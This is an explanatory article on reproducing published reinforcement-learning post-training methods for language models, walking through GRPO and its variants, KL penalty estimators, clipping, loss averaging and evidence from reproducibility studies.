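# Reproducing published reinforcement-learning post-training methods without the original code

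## Reinforcement-learning post-training and what it means to reproduce it

Post-training is the training a language model receives after its initial training on large amounts of text. The initial training produces a model that can continue a passage plausibly, and post-training makes it answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides post-training into fine-tuning on example answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like the ones that scored well.

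Papers in this area usually present an objective, the quantity that training is meant to maximise, and a table of gains on benchmarks. Reproducing such a paper means testing independently whether the gains appear again. Often there is no usable code, so anyone attempting this has to rebuild much of the method from the text.

### One training step

An example problem is "A crate holds 24 jars. How many jars do 17 crates hold?" The answer is 408. Training starts from a base model, which here means whatever model the run begins with, whether it has only been pretrained or has also been instruction-tuned.

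The training program sends the problem to the model and samples, say, four responses. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The program draws from those probabilities instead of always taking the most likely token, so the four responses differ. Each complete response is called a rollout. Suppose one rollout adds 240 and 168 and ends at 408, while the others end at 398, 418 and 41.

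Next, a verifier scores the four responses. For arithmetic, the verifier can be a few lines of code that extract the final number and compare it with the stored answer. It returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so the four rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

Reinforcement-learning algorithms often compare a response's reward with a baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years a standard algorithm, gets its baseline from a second network trained to predict how well a response will score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, drops that network and compares each response with the others to the same prompt. The mean reward in the example is 0.25, and subtracting it gives the correct response an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25. (GRPO in its original form also divides by the standard deviation of the group's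 rewards.) If all four responses had reached 408, or none had, every advantage would be zero and the model would have learned nothing from this problem.

The last part is the update. Reinforcement-learning researchers call the model a policy, and the policy gradient is the direction in which to change the model's weights so that the expected reward rises. For the four responses it is

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{response}_i \mid \text{problem})$$

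Here θ is the weights, π is the probability that the model gives to the whole response, and A is the advantage. The gradient term is the change in the weights that would make that response more likely. Multiplying it by +0.75 raises the probability of the correct response, and multiplying it by −0.25 lowers the probability of each wrong one. The learning rate sets how far the weights move. Many methods add a KL penalty to keep the model close to a reference model, though Lambert notes that many reasoning projects have switched it off.

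The training signal is crude because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a rollout calculates 24 × 10 correctly but makes a mistake on the next line, training lowers the probability of both lines.

A training run repeats this step many times over large batches of problems. The program saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at one point in training, and the researchers report the score of one of them. Chance affects the order of the problems and every token the program draws. A seed is the number that starts the random-number generator. Fixing it removes some of the variation between runs but seldom all of it, because parallel hardware can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently.

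### Three aims

Researchers use "reproduce", "replicate" and "repeat" more or less interchangeably, which hides how different the undertakings are. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reviews 101 papers on the subject and sorts them by aim. Three of its categories matter most for post-training.

The most direct check is to rerun the original code on the original data, which Raff and colleagues call reproducibility in the strict sense. If accuracy on word problems rises by the published amount, the second team has shown that the program produces the published results and runs on someone else's machines, but not that it does what the paper describes. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 408, and the verifier accepts any response containing that number, including one that lists every number from 400 to 420. A second team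 running the same code would have the same fault and still reproduce the published gain.

The original code is often unavailable. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, counted public code for papers at five large machine-learning and computer-vision conferences from 2021 to 2025. Between 40% and 50% of papers had it, depending on the conference, and the share fell at all five in 2025. Some of that code covers only testing a finished model, not training it. Hicsonmez and colleagues also describe full releases that differ from the paper's account or contain mistakes, such as training on test data, that no reader could detect from the text. Their counts are for the whole field, so the figure for reinforcement learning on language models may differ.

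Re-implementation means writing new code from the paper's description to try to recover the same result. Success is stronger evidence than a rerun, because two programs written separately by different people are unlikely to share a bug. It also shows that the description was sufficient. Failure is harder to interpret, because the new code may contain an error, the paper may omit a step, the original run may have had a lucky seed, or the claim may be false. The most informative attempts are therefore often those in which the second team writes its own code but can consult the original when the results disagree.

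A team may instead want to know whether the claim holds in a new setting, such as with chemistry questions in place of jars and crates, another base model, or written criticism in place of a score. The nearest category in Raff and colleagues is adaptability, the use of the original code on new data. It was the main concern of only 4.0% of the papers they reviewed, compared with 16.8% for reruns and 15.8% for re-implementation. A new setting tests how general a method is, but a failure there does not refute the original result. Unless the team first recovered the original result with the same code, it also can't tell whether the failure comes from a limit of the method or a bug in the new program.

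### What papers leave out

Training on the jar problem involves decisions that the printed objective does not settle. These include the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before a run, such as the learning rate and the number of responses per problem. The wording of the prompt also affects the reward. If the verifier looks for the answer inside a box and the prompt never mentions a box, a correct response without one scores 0. Other decisions are which data to use, including whether to filter out problems the model already finds easy, and whether the reward code accepts answers such as "408 jars" and "408.0". The stopping rule determines when training ends and which checkpoint supplies the published score. Software versions matter too, partly because the program that samples responses and the program that updates the weights are often separate and can compute different probabilities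 for the same token from the same weights.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, set off much of this reproduction work. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek released the models and named its approach, GRPO with rule-based rewards, but withheld the training data and configurations. Other groups assembled their own data and training procedures, and some reached comparable performance.

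The documentation of TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for post-training, records such gaps in more detail. Its *Paper Index* lists published methods, most with settings that a user can copy to approximate the paper's experiment. Comments beside the settings give the source of many of the values, which is not always the paper.

The entry for GRPO is the clearest case. The maintainers comment that *DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced the method, does not specify its hyperparameters, so they use values from DeepSeek's later work on R1: 16 responses per question, up to 32,768 tokens per response, and a weight of 0.001 on the KL penalty. DeepSeek left these values out of its first account of R1 and published them in a later version. The comment may be an overstatement, since *DeepSeekMath* does list some settings for its own run. Either way, a user who copies the entry to reproduce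 *DeepSeekMath* trains with settings from R1.

The GSPO paper gives the clipping limits for its method, a variant of GRPO, but not the weight on the KL penalty. That value, zero, comes from a GitHub comment on a pull request to a different training library. Someone re-implementing GSPO from the paper alone would have had to guess it.

The DAPO entry is incomplete for a different reason. TRL does not support dynamic sampling, one of DAPO's five components, which drops problems whose responses all receive the same score and so have zero advantage. DAPO has an open-source release, so the gap is in the library rather than the paper. The entry for *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* carries the same warning because that paper's main results build on DAPO.

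In other entries, the maintainers filled gaps themselves. They took the settings for Dr. GRPO, another variant, from its authors' code repository. For DeepSeek-V3.2, they found two values missing, so they took one from the R1 paper and suggested their own starting point for the other. They claim only that a user can "partially reproduce" the ScaleRL recipe. By contrast, every value in the INTELLECT-2 entry has a reference to a section of the paper. The maintainers recorded only what their own configurations needed, which is mostly numbers, so the index doesn't list every omission and includes little about prompts, training data or stopping rules.

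### How much the missing details matter

Concern about reproducing published methods is older than reinforcement learning on language models. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) reported on his attempts to implement 255 machine-learning papers published between 1984 and 2017. He did not look at the authors' code, even when they had released it, and excluded any paper whose code he had seen before he succeeded in reproducing it. A paper generally passed if he could confirm at least 75% of its claims with his own code, with some latitude for large speed-ups and for rankings of methods. Of the 255 papers, 162 (63.5%) passed.

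Raff then tested which of 26 features were associated with successful reproduction. Readability had the strongest relationship, but he measured it by how many times he had to read a paper before he had a nearly complete implementation, so it partly measures the outcome itself. Papers that specified their hyperparameters or had more tables were reproduced more often, while those with more equations per page were reproduced less often. Releasing code made no significant difference, which is less surprising given that Raff never used the released code.

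Raff contacted authors about 50 of the papers he tried to reproduce. He reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied and one of the 24 whose authors did not. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on the NeurIPS conference's reproducibility programme, gives these results as 85% and 4% and cautions that authors who knew their results would hold up may have been more willing to help. The 50 papers also seem to have been harder to reproduce, since Raff succeeded with 46% of them, compared with 68% of the rest.

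Raff did all the implementing alone, much of it for his own software library, so the 63.5% reproduction rate reflects one person's experience with papers he found interesting. It probably overstates the chances of reproducing post-training work. Raff had access to a computing cluster but never reproduced a paper that required one, and large reinforcement-learning runs on language models usually need one.

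Raff kept no record of why individual attempts failed, though he recalled unclear notation, missing steps and "minor" unstated details that made a big difference. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of such details in one algorithm, PPO. They compared OpenAI's released code with the PPO paper and found nine additions that the paper described barely or not at all, including a rule for rescaling rewards, a learning rate that shrinks during training, and a particular way of setting the initial weights.

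They then trained simulated walking and hopping robots with PPO and with its predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), each with and without the additions. Each average reward comes from at least 80 trained agents.

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| TRPO with PPO's additions | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| PPO, core algorithm only | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
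| PPO with the additions | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |

Without the additions, the two algorithms are close, with TRPO slightly ahead on Walker2d. On all three tasks, the additions change the reward more than the choice of algorithm does. A bug-free reimplementation of only the core of PPO would have scored 15% to 17% below the full version. However, Engstrom and colleagues searched over combinations of the additions for TRPO but took PPO's from OpenAI's code, so TRPO's lead on Humanoid may be partly due to extra tuning. They also released their own code.

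Using an established library avoids having to write the algorithm, but results can depend heavily on which library is used. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared five public implementations of PPO, including OpenAI's original. They matched the hyperparameters to the original publication as closely as they could and trained five agents per game with each implementation on 56 Atari games, for a total of 1,400 runs. With OpenAI's Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL, half of the runs beat a professional human tester. With RLlib and Tianshou, fewer than 15% did.

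The three stronger implementations still differed significantly from one another in nine games. Hundal and colleagues read the source code and traced part of this to a default in a supporting package, which let episodes in OpenAI's version run past the 108,000-frame limit that applied in the other two. When they imposed the same limit on OpenAI's version, its average score on the game Atlantis fell from about 2.09 million to 0.85 million, in line with the others, and the differences disappeared in three of the nine games. Two other discrepancies in the code made no difference. The developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL later pointed to two more that might explain the differences in the remaining six games.

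The gap between 50% and 15% needs careful interpretation because its causes are only partly known. Tianshou's developers traced their library's poor results to a misleading code example in their repository, so the fault was in the instructions more than in the algorithm. RLlib's developers had not responded about PPO, so the cause there is unknown. The distinction makes little practical difference to someone trying to reproduce a paper, since most people would follow the library's own example.

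Hundal and colleagues, who also released their code, then tested whether changing the library can alter a scientific conclusion. Using the Stable Baselines3 version of DDPG, an algorithm for continuous control, they repeated three experiments from a 2017 study by Islam and colleagues on the algorithm's best settings. Islam and colleagues had described their settings and implementation in detail. The advice on batch size held up, but the network design and reward scale that had clearly performed best in 2017 now only tied with alternatives. Hundal and colleagues do not call the earlier findings incorrect, but their evidence suggests that the findings depended on the implementation and that a reader who applied the advice with another library might not have gotten the promised benefit.

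## From the printed objective to a working loss function

Papers usually print their objective in one or two lines. Training software needs a loss, which is a number it computes from a batch of responses and then lowers by changing the model's weights. Since the objective is meant to be maximised, the loss is its negative. The rest of the conversion leaves room for choice, and GRPO illustrates most of the places where two careful programmers can write different code.

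### The GRPO objective

For one question and a group of G responses, the objective in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) amounts to

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\Big(\min\big[r_{i,t}A_i,\ c_{i,t}A_i\big]-\beta K_{i,t}\Big)$$

where

$$r_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token }t)}{\pi_{old}(\text{token }t)},\qquad A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here L_i is the length of response i in tokens, and R_i is its reward. The index t runs over the tokens, and each π is the probability of a token given the question and the tokens before it. The term c is r clipped to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and β is the weight on the KL penalty K.

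The importance ratio, r, is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the program sampled it. If a token had probability 0.50 when sampled and has 0.55 now, its ratio is 1.1. Sampling is slow, so many programs make several updates with one batch of responses. After the first update, those responses come from a slightly outdated model, and the ratio corrects for this.

Clipping limits how far one batch can move a token's probability. With ε at 0.2, the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one is clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2. A token in a response with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio passes 1.2, and a token in a response with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. In the other two cases, the token still contributes when its ratio is outside the range, because the formula takes the smaller of the clipped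 and unclipped terms. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) works through all four cases for a related loss. Suppose a token in a wrong response with advantage −1 has become more likely, with a ratio of 1.5. The unclipped term is −1.5 and the clipped one is −1.2, so the minimum is −1.5 and the update lowers the token's probability. A program that clips the ratio but omits the minimum does not make this correction.

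*Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) first gives the objective with the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms. Its later analysis uses an equation that gives zero weight to every token whose probability ratio is outside the clipping range, whatever the sign of its advantage. Code written from the later equation would train differently from code written from the first.

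If the program makes only one update per batch, every ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect. The code still needs the ratio because its gradient trains the model. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the TRL library's documentation for GRPO, writes the ratio in this case as the token's probability divided by the same probability under a stop-gradient, which makes the program treat a quantity as a constant when it computes gradients. The ratio's value is then 1 and its gradient is that of log π, as in the policy gradient. Without the stop-gradient, the program would divide a number by itself, so the gradient would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the rewards, with no error message.

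The value of the loss is also misleading. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so with one update per batch and no KL penalty, the loss above is zero whether or not the model is improving. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises against using the loss to monitor training.

### One name, several formulas

Papers use the name GRPO for different formulas. Dong and colleagues average over the tokens in each response and then over the responses, as *DeepSeekMath* does, but drop the KL penalty. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, sum the terms for all tokens in the group and divide by the total number of tokens. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) sums over tokens without dividing by length. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), the "standard GRPO objective"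 has one ratio for the whole response instead of one per token.

Some of these formulas may be shorthand. *Prioritizing the Best* changes only the reward, not the optimiser, so its experiments could have run on a library's ordinary token-level code, but a reader can't tell from the equation. Adhinarta and colleagues released their code, so a reader can check what they ran.

A library's implementation can also differ from the published loss. By default, TRL's GRPO trainer does not divide by each response's length, and it sets the KL weight to zero. Hugging Face documents both departures from the original, and anyone who wants *DeepSeekMath*'s loss has to change both settings.

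Even DeepSeek has changed the GRPO formula between models. Fontana and colleagues fit ten GRPO-style methods into one equation whose adjustable parts are the weight on each token, the ratio and the regularisation term. Two of the ten are DeepSeek's own versions, one for R1 and one for DeepSeek-V3.2. In Fontana and colleagues' table, the V3.2 version, unlike the R1 version, leaves out the standard deviation, masks some tokens and multiplies the KL penalty by the importance ratio.

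### Averaging over tokens

Suppose a group has a correct response of 100 tokens and a wrong one of 900, with rewards of 1 and 0 and advantages of +1 and −1. Averaging the loss within each response and then across the two gives each response half the weight, which is 1/200 per token for the correct one and 1/1,800 per token for the wrong one. Dividing the summed loss by the number of tokens in the group instead gives every token a weight of 1/1,000. The wrong response then has 90% of the weight, so the update mostly discourages it.

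*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a variant, Dr. GRPO, with a third rule that divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length. With a maximum of 1,000 tokens and two responses, every token has a weight of 1/2,000. The split within this group is again 10% to 90%. This rule differs from token averaging only when groups vary in length, so the last column of the table adds a second group, with two responses of 100 tokens each.

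| Divisor | Token in the correct response | Token in the wrong response | Share of weight, correct and wrong | Token in the second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each response's length, then the number of responses | 1/200 | 1/1,800 | 50% and 50% | 1/200 |
| All tokens in the group | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 | 10% and 90% | 1/200 |
| A constant 1,000 per response | 1/2,000 | 1/2,000 | 10% and 90% | 1/2,000 |

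Token averaging gives a token in the short group five times the weight of one in the long group, while the constant divisor gives them equal weight.

Averaging over "all tokens" is ambiguous. The printed formula in *DAPO* (2025), which popularised token averaging, divides by the number of tokens in the group of responses to one question. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) cites *DAPO* for dividing by the number of tokens in the whole batch. Dividing by the batch total gives tokens in different groups equal weight within a step, though the total still changes from step to step.

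Liu and colleagues object to averaging the loss within each response because it penalises each token less in long wrong answers. A token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens has nine times the weight of a token in a wrong answer of 900. Training therefore favours longer wrong answers and shorter correct ones. Their derivation of the policy gradient from the expected reward contains no division by length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives a similar account and adds evidence from simpler fine-tuning methods, where a model trained on correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct responses.

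Liu and colleagues inspected five open-source implementations of PPO, including those in TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, and found that all five divided the loss by response length, although the PPO objective, as they state it, has no such division. They suspect the habit came from pretraining, where software packs text into sequences of equal length, so taking the mean is the same as dividing by a constant. Someone who implemented PPO from the formula would therefore have had a different loss from someone who used any of these libraries.

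**Gradient accumulation** can change the average without anyone editing the loss. When a batch doesn't fit in memory, the program splits it into smaller pieces, computes a gradient for each and combines them before updating the weights. Suppose the 100-token response falls in one piece and the 900-token response in another. If the program averages over tokens in each piece and then averages the two results, each response again gets half the weight. The code appears to compute a token average, but the loss is the per-response average. Moving to a GPU with enough memory for the whole batch would restore the token average. Counting the tokens in the whole batch first and using that total as the divisor for every piece fixes the problem, and a constant divisor avoids it.

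A **truncated response**, one that reaches the length limit before giving an answer, normally scores 0, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point. An implementation can keep it as a wrong answer or mask it so that none of its tokens contribute to the loss, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as overlong filtering. TRL offers masking as a setting. DAPO also has a softer option, a penalty that depends on length, which *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) explains as a way to make the reward less noisy.

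The instruction "We mask truncated responses" is incomplete because it doesn't specify whether those responses count towards the group's mean reward. For example, suppose four responses have rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the last is truncated. The correct response is 0.75 above the mean if the truncated response is included, and 0.67 above it if not. The programmer also has to decide whether to count the masked tokens in the divisor when averaging the loss.

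### Dividing by the standard deviation

The next choice is how to compute the advantage. One option is to subtract the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight with one correct answer, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the correct response gets an advantage of 0.875/0.331, or 2.65, and each wrong one gets −0.38. If four of the eight are correct, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct response gets 1 and each wrong one gets −1.

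Without the division, a correct response would get 0.875 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. Dividing multiplies the advantages by about 3 in the first group and by 2 in the second, which shifts weight towards questions that the model almost always fails or almost always solves. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, and Dr. GRPO removes it by subtracting the mean without dividing. They are right that the division doesn't follow from the expected-reward objective, but extra weight on rare successes could still be useful in practice, so whether to keep it is an empirical question.

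std(R) can also mean two different formulas. The figures above use the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by 8. The sample standard deviation divides by 7 and gives advantages of 2.47 and 0.94 instead of 2.65 and 1. NumPy defaults to the population formula and PyTorch to the sample formula.

For groups of a fixed size, switching from the population to the sample standard deviation multiplies every advantage by the same factor, about 0.94 for groups of eight and 0.71 for pairs. The usual optimiser, AdamW, mostly cancels this factor because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. Fontana and colleagues prove that multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the updates unchanged if there is no KL penalty and AdamW's stability constant is negligible. With a KL penalty, the factor changes the balance between reward and penalty. They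 add that some reinforcement-learning code uses a stability constant of 10⁻⁵ instead of PyTorch's 10⁻⁸ and that papers often omit the value.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, the standard deviation is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. *Prioritizing the Best* adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantages zero. *DAPO*'s dynamic sampling replaces these groups, so the batch keeps its full number of useful questions. TRL can instead take the mean within each group and the standard deviation across the whole batch.

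### Estimating and placing the KL penalty

For complete responses y to a prompt, the KL divergence from the reference model is

$$D_{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}\right]$$

There are far too many possible responses to compute the KL divergence exactly, so programs estimate it from sampled tokens. The simplest estimator, K1, is the log ratio log(π_θ/π_ref). GRPO uses K3, which is ρ − 1 − log ρ with ρ = π_ref/π_θ. Both have the correct average, but K3 has lower variance and is never negative.

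The program can subtract either estimator from the reward, treating it as a constant, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. Lambert notes that PPO traditionally subtracted it from the reward, that GRPO adds it to the loss, and that other versions are also in use.

The placement matters because an estimator with the correct average can have the wrong gradient. Changing the weights changes the value of the estimator K for a given response, and it also changes which responses the model is likely to write. The full gradient therefore has two terms:

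$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[K]=\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta K]+\mathbb{E}[K\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)]$$

Placing K in the loss produces only the first term, because the software can't differentiate through random sampling. Placing K in the reward instead produces only the second term, because the policy gradient multiplies each reward by the gradient of log π.

For K1, the reference model does not depend on θ, so the gradient of K1 is the gradient of log π. Its average is

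$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. K1 in the loss therefore adds noise but, on average, no penalty. K1 works in the reward because the first term of the gradient is zero, so the second term is the entire gradient.

For example, suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained model gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. The correct gradient of the divergence with respect to the probability of A is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. It is positive, so the penalty pushes A's probability back towards 0.5. The table compares this gradient with the expected gradient from each placement, and also shows what Shah and colleagues saw when they trained language models.

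| Estimator and placement | Expected gradient in the example (correct: 0.405) | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.405 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable at several penalty weights |
| K3 in the reward | −0.011 | Partial or complete collapse at every penalty weight |
| K3 in the loss | 0.417 | Stable, with lower accuracy than K1 in the reward |

In this example, subtracting K3, an estimate of the KL divergence, from the reward pushes the model away from the reference model. K3 is 0.016 for A and 0.027 for B, so B gets the larger penalty even though the model already chooses B less often than the reference model does. Adding K3 to the loss instead gives nearly the correct gradient here because the two models are still close. On average, it gives the gradient of KL(reference ‖ model) rather than KL(model ‖ reference), and the difference between those gradients grows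 as the models move apart.

Shah and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the base model Qwen2.5-7B on the 7,500 training questions of MATH, a set of competition problems. They used penalty weights of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, with five responses per question and one update per batch. The final scores are averages over 32 samples per problem (avg@32) and three seeds, though it is unclear from the paper whether the seeds were separate training runs or only repeated evaluations.

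With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every weight except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1. The paper's text and a figure caption are inconsistent about whether Qwen was stable at 0.1. When its training was stable, Qwen did about as well as it did with no penalty, as expected from the derivation.

K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss on two mathematics benchmarks and on three out-of-domain tests of college physics, chemistry and biology. At a weight of 0.05, Qwen's average relative improvement over K3 in the loss was 6.21% in mathematics and 19.06% out of domain. Llama's was 15.94% in mathematics and 3.65% out of domain.

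Another experiment supports the gradient explanation. Adding an estimator to both the reward and the loss restores both terms of the full gradient. When Shah and colleagues did this with K3 on Qwen, at a weight of 0.1, training no longer collapsed, and this configuration had the best out-of-domain scores of the four they compared.

The size of the accuracy gap is harder to interpret because, at the same nominal weight, K3 in the loss may have restrained the model more strongly. Lower penalty weights gave higher accuracy throughout, and the model trained with K3 in the loss stayed closer to the reference by one measure. Tuning each weight separately would test this explanation. Shah and colleagues also replaced GRPO's advantages in these runs, comparing each reward with the mean of the other responses' rewards without dividing by the standard deviation. In ordinary GRPO, a penalty inside the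 reward would also be divided by the standard deviation, so its strength would vary from group to group.

On a code-reasoning task with Qwen3-4B, training worked best without a KL penalty. The penalty helped when sampling ran several updates behind training, which keeps all the hardware busy. None of the four placements has the correct gradient in that setting, but training remained stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, and was unstable without a penalty.

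Shah and colleagues ran the experiments in the public libraries verl and Prime-RL. Their paper doesn't link to any code of their own, but it lists the settings that put K1 in the reward in three libraries. In verl, the setting for K1 is "kl", which would be easy to overlook.

### Clip ranges for tokens and for whole responses

A clip range is meaningful only with the ratio it limits. DAPO keeps GRPO's token ratios but sets a wider limit above 1 than below it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the values as 0.2 below and 0.28 above. The wider upper limit is meant to let unlikely tokens gain more probability. With a limit of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it stops contributing to the gradient, whereas one with probability 0.9 can rise to 1.

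*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), which introduced GSPO, replaces the token ratios with a single ratio for each response, on the grounds that the reward also applies to the whole response. *HISPO* (2026) writes this ratio as the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s_i=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{L_i} r_{i,t}\Big)^{1/L_i}$$

The root makes it possible to use one range for responses of all lengths. If every token becomes 0.1% more likely, the product of the ratios is 1.11 over 100 tokens and 2.72 over 1,000 tokens. The geometric mean is 1.001 in both cases.

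That also makes the useful clipping range tiny. Dong and colleagues used 0.2 on both sides for token ratios, but 0.0003 below and 0.0004 above for GSPO. A range of 0.2 would almost never clip anything in GSPO, since the tokens of a response would have to become 20% more likely on average. A range of 0.0003 on token ratios would clip most tokens whose probability had changed at all. The formula printed in *Prioritizing the Best* uses the whole-response ratio without the root, so neither range would suit it for long responses.

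Recording how much the program clips is a good check. When Dong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, token clipping affected 0.1% to 0.35% of tokens at the steps they report, while GSPO's clipping rate was 8.5% to 15.3%. A re-implementation of GSPO that clips nothing after several updates probably has the wrong clipping range.

Clipping doesn't strictly limit how far the policy can move in any of these methods. Fontana and colleagues point out that AdamW keeps a running average of past gradients, so it continues to move the weights in the same direction after clipping has set the current gradient to zero. A re-implementation with the right clipping range but different momentum settings can therefore drift further from the model that generated the responses.

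### Stop-gradients outside the ratio

The program must treat the old probabilities, the advantages and any KL estimate in the reward as constants when it computes the gradient. Printed formulas often omit this requirement.

Self-distillation has the same requirement, more obviously. It trains a model to match the predictions it makes when it also sees extra information, such as a solution. The same weights act as teacher when given the solution and as student when not. In their loss equation, Adhinarta and colleagues mark a stop-gradient on the teacher's predictions and another on the sampling of responses. Without the stop-gradient on the teacher, training could reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore the solution, so that its predictions match the student's and the student learns nothing from the solution.

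### How much the choices change accuracy

Dr. GRPO is a good place to start because its paper has a striking headline result. Its 7B model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, while the other reinforcement-learning models of that size in the comparison scored between 13.3% and 26.7%. However, those models differed in their training data, prompts and algorithms as well as their losses, and the table has no 7B model trained in the same way with ordinary GRPO. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the lead over the nearest of these models is five problems. On two of the other four benchmarks, PRIME-Zero-7B scored several points higher than the Dr. GRPO model.

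Liu and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with the same questions, prompt and reward for both losses, and released their code. The main difference was in response length. Under GRPO, responses kept growing after the reward had levelled off, while under Dr. GRPO they did not, and wrong answers on the benchmarks were much shorter. This supports the claim in their abstract that Dr. GRPO uses fewer tokens while maintaining reasoning performance, so a re-implementation that saves tokens without raising accuracy has not failed.

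The choice of loss also made little difference in *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), which compares training on correct responses with training on incorrect ones. The trends stayed the same when the comparison was rerun with Dr. GRPO's loss to rule out length bias as the cause.

The most direct ablations are small-scale. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, wrote GRPO from scratch and trained OLMo-2-0425-1B, a pretrained-only model with one billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Each run lasted 80 steps and used eight responses per question, and each variant had two seeds. Hou released the code and the run records.

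The standard loss, which averages within each response and divides by the standard deviation, scored 52.6% on held-out questions with its one seed. Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4% with its two seeds. The average scores of the four variants ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, and the two seeds of a single variant differed by up to 1.8 points. Hou concludes that the variants are within seed noise. That is a fair conclusion for Dr. GRPO and the standard loss, but the full range of 4 points is more than twice the largest gap between seeds, so two seeds can't rule out a real difference between the best and worst variants. Responses in the standard run averaged only about 110 to 140 tokens, and averaging within responses could matter more when they range from hundreds to thousands of tokens.

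Clipping had a clearer effect, but only when the data were out of date. In the standard runs, Hou accumulated gradients over 32 pieces of a batch and made one update. In a second experiment, Hou turned accumulation off, so the program made 32 updates in a row on the same batch of responses.

| Treatment of outdated responses | Seed 0 | Seed 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No importance ratio | 48.1% | 49.1% |
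| Token ratio without clipping | 48.0% | 46.3% |
| Token ratio, clip range 0.2 | 53.8% | 52.1% |
| GSPO, clip range 0.0003 | 52.3% | 53.1% |

Both clipped versions matched the standard run, and both unclipped versions scored 3.5 to 6.3 points lower. Using the ratio without clipping was no better than omitting the ratio, probably because a few tokens with very large ratios dominated the update. Whether clipping was necessary thus depended on a setting that many papers would treat as only a matter of memory use.

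In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) removed the ratio and clipping from GRPO, kept the rest and trained three instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 1,800 GSM8K problems. Average accuracy on five English-language mathematics benchmarks was 26.5%, 38.3% and 20.2% with the simpler loss, compared with 25.6%, 37.3% and 20.1% for GRPO. On two Chinese benchmarks, the simpler loss was 3.6 or 3.7 points better for the two Qwen models and 3.5 points worse for Llama. They report one score per model and method and no estimate of seed variation, so differences of this size are weak evidence of which loss is better.

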